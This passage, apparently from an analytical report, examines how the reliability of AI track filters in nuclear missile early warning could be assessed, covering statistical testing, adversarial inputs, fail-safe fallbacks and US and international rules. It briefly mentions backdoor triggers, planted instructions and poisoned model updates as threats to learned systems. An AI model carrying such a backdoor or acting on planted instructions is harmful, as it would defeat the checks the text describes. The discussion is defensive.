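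Engineers also cannot escape the limit by combining two systems, unless they can show that the two fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, several versions of a program each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together about once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the risk of joint failure several hundredfold. The same problem arises when infrared satellites are combined with radars. Ruling out a shared cause of false alarms that acts once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without such a false alarm.

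Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years of testing, while a system with one input a month would need 16 days. Software that recognises nuclear attacks might seem to qualify. If each simulated attack took one second, testers could run three million of them in 35 days. If the software missed none, they could claim a miss rate below one in a million.

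That claim would hold only for attacks like those in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), after cheap computing had made such large tests feasible. They observed that the doubt was now about other things, such as the software that runs the tests and the rule that decides whether each answer is correct. For tests of nuclear attack detection, people who have never observed such an attack would have to write both.

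### Giving credit for other evidence

Counting launches leaves out what else engineers know about a system, such as how carefully they designed it and how it performed in earlier tests. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a prior in detail, and when a test produces no failures, those details can determine the result.

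Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, for instance 90% confidence that the system meets its design target. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive the result for n trials without a failure:

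Confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the failure rate the assessor wants to claim, ε is a stricter design target, and θ is the confidence, before the test, that the system meets that target. Under the least favourable prior, a system that fails to meet the claim has a failure rate only just above p, because such a system is the hardest to expose by testing.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

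The reduction in the evidence required would be similar for a missile filter. Suppose its designers aim for one miss in a million launches, and an assessor wants to claim fewer than one in 10,000. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the filter meets the designers' target, the formula requires about 7,500 real launches without a miss, or 116 years of launches instead of 460. With 10% prior confidence, it requires about 52,000 launches, or 800 years.

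Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on the record of similar systems, or on verifying a simple safety device that can override the machine learning. Neither provides much evidence of how a learned filter would perform in an attack. For attacks n is zero, so the formula returns θ unchanged. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand would still be 90% confident, and the whole claim would rest on that initial judgement.

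The method also depends on good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend it to software that raises alarms, which can fail through a false alarm or a missed one. They compare an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that something failed. In one scenario, after a single failure, the better-informed assessor can never regain the required confidence, however long the software then runs without error. The other assessor can, although the software and its history are the same. The result depends on the assessors' initial beliefs, but it shows that records that omit the kind of failure can make even a cautious assessment too optimistic.

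### Making rare failures common in a simulator

If a failure is rare because the conditions that cause it are rare, testers can simulate those conditions more often and correct for this afterwards. This is called importance sampling. The estimated failure rate from N simulated cases is:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in case xᵢ and 0 otherwise. f(xᵢ) is the probability of that case in real use, and g(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulator. The ratio f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) gives less weight to cases that the simulator produces more often than they occur in real use.

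Suppose a filter misses missiles only when thick cloud coincides with a failing sensor, and these conditions occur in one launch in 100,000. Testers simulate 1,000 launches, half of them in these conditions, and the filter misses 50. Each miss has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, testers would need about a million simulated launches to expect one miss.

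The saving depends on knowing f. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulator or similarly detailed information. In a nuclear attack, jamming and damage might make sensor failures common. If one launch in ten met the bad conditions, the same filter would miss 1% of missiles, 10,000 times the estimate. The method also wrongly estimates the miss rate as zero if the simulator never produces the conditions that cause the filter to fail.

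Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail, rather than estimating its failure rate. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as noise in each measurement, and adjusts them step by step. It scores highest when it makes the system fail using fairly probable disturbances. For a missile filter, it might find that two slightly late measurements and a patch of cloud are enough to hide a launch.

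Engineers can then fix that weakness. The search depends on the simulator representing the disturbances and their probabilities correctly, and it does not add up the probabilities of all the ways to fail. The most likely sequence might have a probability of one in a billion, but 10,000 similarly likely sequences would bring the total risk to about one in 100,000. If the search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

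Testers can estimate the risk that a language model will give a dangerous answer, even if that answer is too rare to observe in testing. They calculate the answer's probability for each test prompt and extrapolate from how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If this trend continued, the worst of a million prompts would have a 1% chance of producing the dangerous answer.

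This can warn developers about a problem that would appear only after wide use. It depends on later prompts resembling the test prompts and on the trend not changing suddenly. A real attack warning would be a new kind of prompt, and a backdoor trigger or a planted instruction could suddenly raise the probability from almost zero to almost one.

### Running silently beside the existing system

A silent trial runs the new filter on live data without letting it discard anything. This has a great advantage over simulation because the sensors, clutter and launches are real.

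Running the filter silently also makes its mistakes easier to identify. Salako and Muhammad describe a difficulty with safety software that is allowed to act. If a car brakes and no collision follows, nobody knows for certain whether the braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A silent filter does not affect events, so analysts can compare its decision on each track with what crews and other sensors later established.

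A silent trial takes longer to reveal rare errors than frequent ones. In one year, the Space Force's filter would process about 78,000 tracks, of which about 65 would be real. If the filter missed 5% of real events, the chance of at least one miss that year would be about 96%. If it missed 0.1%, the chance would be only about 6%. A year without a miss would suggest that the miss rate is no higher than about 4.6%.

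These figures assume that analysts learn the truth about every track, that nobody changes the filter during the trial, and that later traffic resembles the traffic in the trial. They also don't account for how crews would behave once they relied on the filter.

After the trial, developers could introduce the filter gradually. Salako and Muhammad cite research on self-driving cars in which each period of safe operation justifies a slightly wider deployment. The filter might at first remove only the most obvious clutter, then more as its record grew. This approach assumes that early failures are tolerable, which might be true of a missed test launch if another sensor caught it, but would not be true of a missed nuclear attack.

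### When an adversary chooses the input

All these methods except adaptive stress testing estimate how often a system fails, which requires some stable pattern in the inputs. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. In early warning, an adversary can choose part of that environment.

Suppose a filter misses one launch in 10,000 because it fails on a rare combination of brightness and flight path. Out of 300 ordinary, independent launches, it would miss an average of 0.03. But an adversary who knew about the flaw and could reproduce that combination might hide all 300 missiles, even though the filter and its measured miss rate had not changed.

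Let m be the miss rate in ordinary launches, and s the chance that an adversary has a method that reliably hides its missiles. The chance of missing a given missile in an attack is then:

P(miss) = s + (1 − s) × m

If m is one in 10,000 and s is 1%, the result is about 1%, a hundred times the measured rate. Another 30,000 successful launches would reduce the uncertainty about m but would hardly change the estimate of s, because those launches were not attempts to deceive the filter. Red teams can provide evidence about s but cannot turn it into a frequency, because s depends on what a particular adversary knows and could change suddenly if a spy stole a copy of the filter.

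An assessor could still reasonably judge s to be very small, given how hard it is to disguise a missile. But that would be a judgement about physics, secrecy and the adversary's skill, and no number of ordinary launches could confirm it.

### Every update weakens past evidence

A record of running without failure applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. They thought the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining an AI model may change far more of its behaviour than repairing a line of code changes in a conventional program.

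If the Space Force retrained its filter monthly, each version would handle only five or six real events. Even if a version missed none of five events, its miss rate could be as high as about 45% (at 95% confidence). The automated retraining that the DIU favours could therefore leave every version with almost no record of its own.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much value the old evidence still has. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the earlier evidence counts, but a small doubt means much more evidence is needed. In their driving example, the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it still needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. For the filter, with a target of one miss in a million, the same 99%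 confidence would mean about 2,100 more real launches, or 32 years of traffic, after each update.

Missile warning has an advantage over driving because developers can replay recorded launches through the new version in minutes. This recovers much of the lost evidence if the recordings were not used in training. But the recordings lose their value as a test if developers keep reusing them, so evaluators need a steady supply of new launches, and about 65 occur each year.

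A change in conditions weakens the evidence even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers autonomous vehicles that developers tested in autumn and winter and want to use in spring and summer. It proposes a way to carry over the earlier record when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Assessors of early warning systems most need evidence about performance during a nuclear attack, when conditions would very probably be worse than in peacetime, so they probably could not justify reusing the peacetime record in this way.

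### Nobody proved the existing system either

Older software and human crews never met a standard of 460 years of evidence, so demanding it from AI may seem unfair. Other industries have also accepted systems without such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for airliner software that set no numerical limits on software errors, because no available method could verify them with enough confidence. Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

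The human record is also weaker evidence than it looks. No false warning has led to a nuclear launch in the 66 years since the first Thule radars began operating. By the rule of three, the chance of such a launch could still be as high as about 4.5% a year, and at that rate one would be more likely than not within 16 years. The people, computers and procedures have also changed many times, so no single system was in place for the whole period.

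The objection is right that AI should not have to be perfect. For ordinary traffic, the fair test is whether it does better than the present system, and this may take much less evidence. If crews working alone missed 5% of real launches, about 60 launches without a miss would be enough to show that a filter missed fewer, which would take less than a year. If crews missed only one in 1,000, it would take 3,000 such launches and 46 years. No one appears to have published the crews' actual miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer.

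Littlewood and Strigini use an alarm system to show how the rule that a new computer must not increase risk can be ambiguous. An alarm system's effect on risk depends on the balance between false and missed alarms, the display and the operators' training. A new alarm is therefore easy to compare with an old one only if the two behave almost identically, and the Space Force's filter is meant to behave differently.

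Some regulators have responded by limiting how much they rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms. In early warning, a similar limit would stop a government from counting on a filter to miss fewer than one missile in 10,000, however good the filter's test results were.

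Neither the present warning system nor an AI replacement has ever faced a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how often either would err in one. The risks still differ, because engineers have had decades to study how the present system fails, and crews have caught its known false alarms. An AI filter that discards tracks could fail in new ways that crews would have no chance to notice. If the filter only highlighted tracks, a miss would matter less because crews could still see the track, and a government could reasonably accept the filter on weaker evidence.

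## What safeguards and rules could take the place of proof?

Engineers cannot prove that AI will work during a nuclear attack, but they can design the whole warning system so that less depends on whether it does. For example, a filter that only highlights tracks needs less evidence of reliability than one that discards them.

### Letting AI sort but not remove

Instead of discarding tracks, a filter can rank them from most to least likely to be a missile. This prevents the worst failure of a discarding filter, in which a real missile is removed before anyone sees it, but it leaves crews with more work. The Space Force's crews would still have about 6,500 tracks a month on their list instead of 1,300, and would have to decide how far down to read. As a compromise, the filter could remove only the clutter that is easiest to recognise. If that were half of the false tracks, crews would have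 about 107 tracks a day instead of more than 200.

Critics doubt that limiting AI to sorting and advice keeps people in control. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI's assessments, or if AI has sped up a crisis so much that they cannot keep up without it. The mammography experiments support her concern, because they suggest a crew might treat the bottom of a ranked list as safe.

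AI could also do slower work, such as searching a month of recordings for signs that a sensor is failing. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were less worried about outputs that people can check without time pressure. But this use of AI would not reduce the crew's workload during a shift, which was the reason for building the filter.

### Checking the label against physics

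Conventional software can calculate whether an object could do what its label implies. After a missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path. If air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the missile's height at that moment are ignored, the farthest it can travel is:

D = 2R × arcsin(Q / (2 − Q)), where Q = v² / (gR)

Here v is the missile's speed when its engines stop, R is the Earth's radius and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At seven kilometres a second, D is about 8,900 kilometres, far enough to reach another continent, but at three it is only about 1,000 kilometres. If a classifier classified an object as a threat to North America, and that object had stopped accelerating at three kilometres a second over central Russia, this check would contradict that result.

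The check guards against confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, because the equation applies even to missiles that nobody has built yet. NORAD benefited from a similar calculation in 1960, when its computers could not predict impact points for radar echoes from the moon. The check would probably not have exposed the simulated attack of November 1979, because missiles in a good simulation follow realistic paths.

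Timing seriously limits the check, because in Blair's timetable the crew makes its first report at minute 4, when a missile's engines may still be burning and its final speed may be unknown. A single infrared satellite measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the software needs a second satellite or an assumption about the flight path to estimate speed. The equation also does not apply to cruise missiles or to weapons that glide and manoeuvre. A track that fails the check should therefore lose the label "ballistic missile" but stay on the screen.

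The classifier and the physics check might also share a fault. If both use the same track data, one wrong clock setting could give both the wrong speed.

### Raw data and frozen versions

Keeping unfiltered sensor data visible guards against errors in filtering and fusion, as direct sensor links did in the 1979 and 1980 incidents. In both incidents, officers mainly needed to know whether the sensors had detected any launches at all. A count of unprocessed detections from each satellite and radar would show this at a glance, even if a crew could not read hundreds of raw tracks in three minutes. This safeguard requires extra displays, communications capacity and trained staff.

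Freezing a model means not retraining or changing it between scheduled releases. Earlier test results then still apply to the model in use, and an attacker has fewer chances to insert a poisoned update. A version that the Space Force kept for two years would handle about 130 real events. If it missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 2.3%, compared with about 45% for a version that also missed none but was replaced after a month.

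A frozen model, however, cannot adapt to new satellites, new missiles or new kinds of clutter. An adversary who stole a copy would also have longer to study it. The DIU prefers automated retraining, which prioritizes keeping a model up to date. Developers could reduce this conflict by training a new version separately and running it silently beside the frozen one. They would replace the old version only after evaluators had approved the new one, and would keep the old one ready to restore.

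### What should happen when the AI fails?

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state. Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda, quoted by Wehsener and colleagues, apply this idea to nuclear command. A fault is more likely to leave weapons unlaunched in states that put more emphasis on preventing unauthorised use. States that put more emphasis on making sure the weapons can be used may have systems that "fail deadly".

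Any response warning software makes to a fault can cause harm in some cases. An enemy can hide an attack by blinding a sensor if the software treats a failed sensor as "no attack", but a broken cable could start a crisis if it treats the failure as a sign of attack. The most cautious fallback is to report that the system has failed, show the crew everything the remaining sensors detect, and return to the older rule-based software.

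Designers would also have to choose what triggers the fallback. Sensible triggers include the loss of a sensor, many unfamiliar inputs, and disagreement with the physics check. All of these are likely in a nuclear attack, so the AI might switch off when the crew had the most tracks to assess. An adversary could also trigger the fallback deliberately.

A government should therefore adopt the AI only if it would be willing to face an attack with the fallback alone. This rule greatly reduces how much must be proved about the AI, but it also limits what the AI can contribute. The AI would mainly save work in peacetime, and the country could not rely on it to detect an attack.

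The fallback also takes continuing work, because engineers have to maintain the older software and crews have to practise with it. In a summary of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee calls for a comprehensive assessment of how AI affects the essential skills of military personnel. That assessment could show whether crews who depend on a filter can still work without one.

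### Giving leaders more time

All the designs above try to make the warning more dependable within the same few minutes. A government could instead stop relying on launch under attack, so it would not need to act on a warning so quickly.

In Blair's timetable, the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. A President who waited until then would have much stronger evidence of an attack, because a faulty chip or a sunlit cloud can trigger a false alarm but cannot cause nuclear explosions. If nothing exploded, the President would not retaliate.

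If a country planned to retaliate only after an attack, failing to detect the missiles would also be less damaging, because it would delay the response but not necessarily prevent it. The country would still want early warning so that bombers could take off and leaders could reach shelter, but its ability to retaliate would not depend on a classifier.

Making it safer to wait would also raise the standard of evidence for launching. In the earlier example, where launching on a false alarm was 99 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the chance of attack had to be above 99% before launching was justified. If better-protected submarines and command posts cut the harm from waiting to a tenth, that threshold would rise to 99.9%, and fewer false alarms could reach it.

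If the attack were real, the United States might lose most of its silo-based missiles, along with leaders and communications links that it needed for a later response. It might also lose the deterrent effect that defenders of launch under attack value. A later response would therefore depend largely on whether the submarines and the means of commanding them survived. Strengthening them would take money and years of work.

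A more limited change would keep the ability to launch under attack but remove that option from standard plans. Some of the deterrent effect would remain, because an enemy could not be sure the missiles would stay in their silos. Some of the danger would also remain, because a frightened President could still use the option.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that officials compare AI with simpler technology and with changes in doctrine and organisation before adopting it. If the aim were to give the President two more minutes, they could compare a faster classifier with a quicker way of connecting the conference call. Participants in the federation's workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for such comparisons.

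### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evaluators can check. For example, the main claim might be that adding version 3 of a missile-warning filter makes neither missed attacks nor false alarms more likely.

The table shows part of such a case for a filter that only ranks tracks.

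| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every fast, climbing track stays near the top of the list | A fixed rule outside the model, with tests | Wrong speed measurements |
| The version in use is the one that evaluators tested | A digital fingerprint checked at every start | A compromised computer that reports a false fingerprint |
| The crew can work without the filter | Unannounced drills with the filter switched off | Drills that are easier than an attack |
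| Staff would notice if the filter began to rank missiles too low | A weekly review of where each real launch appeared in the list | A fault that occurs only in an attack |
| Nobody treats the ranking as confirmation of an attack | Procedures that require unfiltered data from two types of sensor | A crew that skips the comparison under pressure |

These claims concern rules, procedures and people, which evaluators can test more directly than a model's ability to recognise a nuclear attack. None of the claims depends on that ability. The last column matters as much as the evidence because it shows reviewers where to look for a failure.

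However, the doubts about each claim add up. Suppose the main claim holds only if five supporting claims are all true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. If at most one of the claims can be false, the chance is 75%. Reviewers should therefore prefer a case with a few well-supported claims to one with a long chain of plausible ones.

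An assurance case can also become a way to defend a decision that officials have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. It would be easy to make the same assumption about missile warning, since no false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch.

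An independent team should therefore try to disprove the case and have the authority to stop the filter from entering service. The team would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, because the structure of the argument does not determine that.

### What American rules require

American policy deals more with who makes nuclear decisions than with how reliable the software behind them must be. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover early warning. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the need for positive human action to carry out the President's decisions. Neither document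 sets a standard for warning software.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has stricter requirements, but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous "functions in weapon systems", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The directive requires realistic testing and enough robustness to limit failures. A filter that ranks missile tracks and a language model that summarises intelligence do not select or attack targets, so both appear to fall outside the directive, even though their output could influence a nuclear launch. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", but his reasons concerned autonomous weapons and missile interceptors, not decision support.

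The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require covered systems to let people supervise and stop them, to have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control, and to keep records of how they select targets.

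The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that covered systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could make the requirement hard to enforce.

The ban on AI launch decisions would not apply to a warning filter, because the filter makes no such decision. The testing rules might apply. The committee's summary refers to "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", and the second term could include a filter, depending on how it is defined. The full draft in the U.S. Senate, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also has sections on the sourcing of AI outputs and on a "functional bill of materials" for AI. Such rules could help evaluators trace a warning or a poisoned component to its source.

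A separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closer to covering early warning. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions any use relating to NC3, as well as decision support in time-sensitive operations. A senior official, no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each such use in writing. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to complete several steps, including:

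- realistic tests of reliability and resilience, "including adversarial conditions where feasible";
- a record of the system's known limitations, ways of failing and assumptions;
- procedures for overriding the system and for continuing without it;
- logs for later investigations, and continuous monitoring in service.

These steps resemble the parts of an assurance case. But the bill's list of uses that the Defense Secretary must designate as high-consequence mentions nuclear targeting and launch, not early warning. The Secretary would probably have to designate a warning filter separately, and could do so on the grounds that a malfunction risked strategic surprise or major mission failure. The bill also requires each step only "as appropriate to the application" and sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

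The defence authorisation act had not become law by late 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, still lists negotiating and passing a joint bill among Congress's remaining tasks. Congress could therefore still change or drop the Senate committee's provisions on AI.

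### International commitments

International statements are even less specific. The November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons does not cover the quality of the warnings those humans receive, so a leader could order a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system without violating the agreement.

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

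| Rule or statement | Status | Covers AI in early warning? | Sets a reliability or robustness requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy statement | Arguably | No |
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Law | Not specifically | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Apparently not | Yes, for weapon systems |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 | Not law | Unclear | Yes, without figures |
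| Gillibrand's bill | Not law | Probably, if the Secretary designates it | Yes, without figures |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political commitment | No | No |
| UN resolution | Not binding | Yes | No binding one |

The Pentagon's general manual for testing AI partly fills the gap, since it covers missile defence and requires tests against deception and poisoned data. But it gives no rule for deciding whether a warning filter is good enough for nuclear use.

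### Reviewing the whole nuclear system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed state periodically carry out a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent review to guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams argues that AI undermines several assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

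A review of this kind covers more than an assurance case for one product. It could find, for example, that a warning filter and an intelligence tool depend on the same commercial model, even though each passed its own tests. Williams also points out that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise and access to highly classified systems, which few people have.

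Fail-safe reviews are weak mainly because a government can ignore their findings, and secrecy may keep outsiders from knowing. A yearly review could also miss changes to a model that is updated every month. Reviewers could require a new review after any major change, though each review would slow development.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests choosing uses of AI according to their risk. Its workshop concluded that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the results. A learned filter meets only some of these conditions. Evaluators can measure how well it handles clutter, and they have real data on test launches but none on nuclear attacks. Nobody reviews a track after the filter has deleted it. By these criteria, a filter that deletes tracks belongs in a higher risk category than the one the workshop gave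 early warning.

The workshop report also recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority. This would be easier to enforce than a general promise of human control, because engineers can show which computers are connected to the launch system. However, people could still pass bad information to the President. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and the participants saw this as a chance to set rules before new equipment arrives.

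### Why one state can hardly verify another's software

A country would benefit from knowing that its rival's warning system was unlikely to produce a false alarm. It might even want to help the rival fix a fault. But an inspection thorough enough to assess the system's classifier would also reveal how to deceive it.

If an inspection raised from 1% to 10% the chance that an adversary could reliably hide its missiles, the chance of missing a given missile would also rise to about 10%, even if the filter almost never missed an ordinary launch. A cautious government would therefore refuse the inspection.

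Software is also easy to change afterwards. A technician can replace a model in minutes, whereas new missile silos take months or years to build and inspectors can count them. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of the approved model without revealing the model, and inspectors could later check whether the file in use matches that fingerprint. But they would have to rely on the state's own computer to identify the file it was running, and the state could use a different model on another computer.

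Some promises about doctrine are just as hard to check. A state could announce that it no longer relied on launch under attack but keep its plans for it, and a rival unable to check might assume that it had. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that states would imagine their adversaries had connected early warning directly to automated launch systems, and that such beliefs could cause escalation.

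Wehsener and colleagues see considerable obstacles to a formal arms control treaty on AI. Governments are uncertain about the technology's benefits and risks, and it is unclear whether a treaty should limit AI systems themselves or how states use them. The researchers instead propose confidence-building measures, which are smaller steps that reduce mistrust or misunderstanding. The four types are promises to give up or limit certain uses, shared standards, education for officials, and better communication in a crisis. The last three are more practical for early warning because they can be useful even if neither side can inspect the other's software.

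### What states could still exchange

Two governments could agree on principles for testing without revealing much about their own systems. These could include that testers should keep some data secret from developers, that every filter should be tested against simulated sensor failures, and that a person should be able to recover any track a learned model deletes. Neither government could confirm that the other followed these principles, but each has its own reasons to avoid a false alarm and might adopt a good test that it had not thought of.

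Incident reports would give engineers examples of real failures, which are scarce. The House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill both include a system for recording AI incidents within the Pentagon, and the Senate version covers near misses. A government could share selected incidents with a rival after removing details that an attacker could use. For example, it could usefully warn the rival's engineers that a test message had entered the live system without revealing the message's format. Governments would probably share old, repaired faults first and hide the most serious ones, so the reports could not show how often each side's system failed.

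Launch notifications are the most direct way to prevent a false alarm. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned launch and impact areas. The other side can check each notice against its own sensors, so the exchange does not depend entirely on trust. Notices also have to reach the people who monitor those sensors. Norway told Russia about its research rocket before the 1995 launch, but the information reportedly never reached the radar crews.

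If an AI filter automatically dismissed every track that matched an announced test, an attacker could announce a test and use it as cover. The software should instead show the test notice beside the track and alert the crew to any difference, such as three missiles when only one was announced.

A hotline could help with unannounced launches, but a simple denial is weak evidence. Suppose an innocent government would always deny attacking, and an attacking government would deny it 90% of the time. A denial would then reduce the odds of an attack by only a tenth. A message that named the rocket, its launch site and its direction would be much stronger evidence, because the crew could compare it with the track on the screen.
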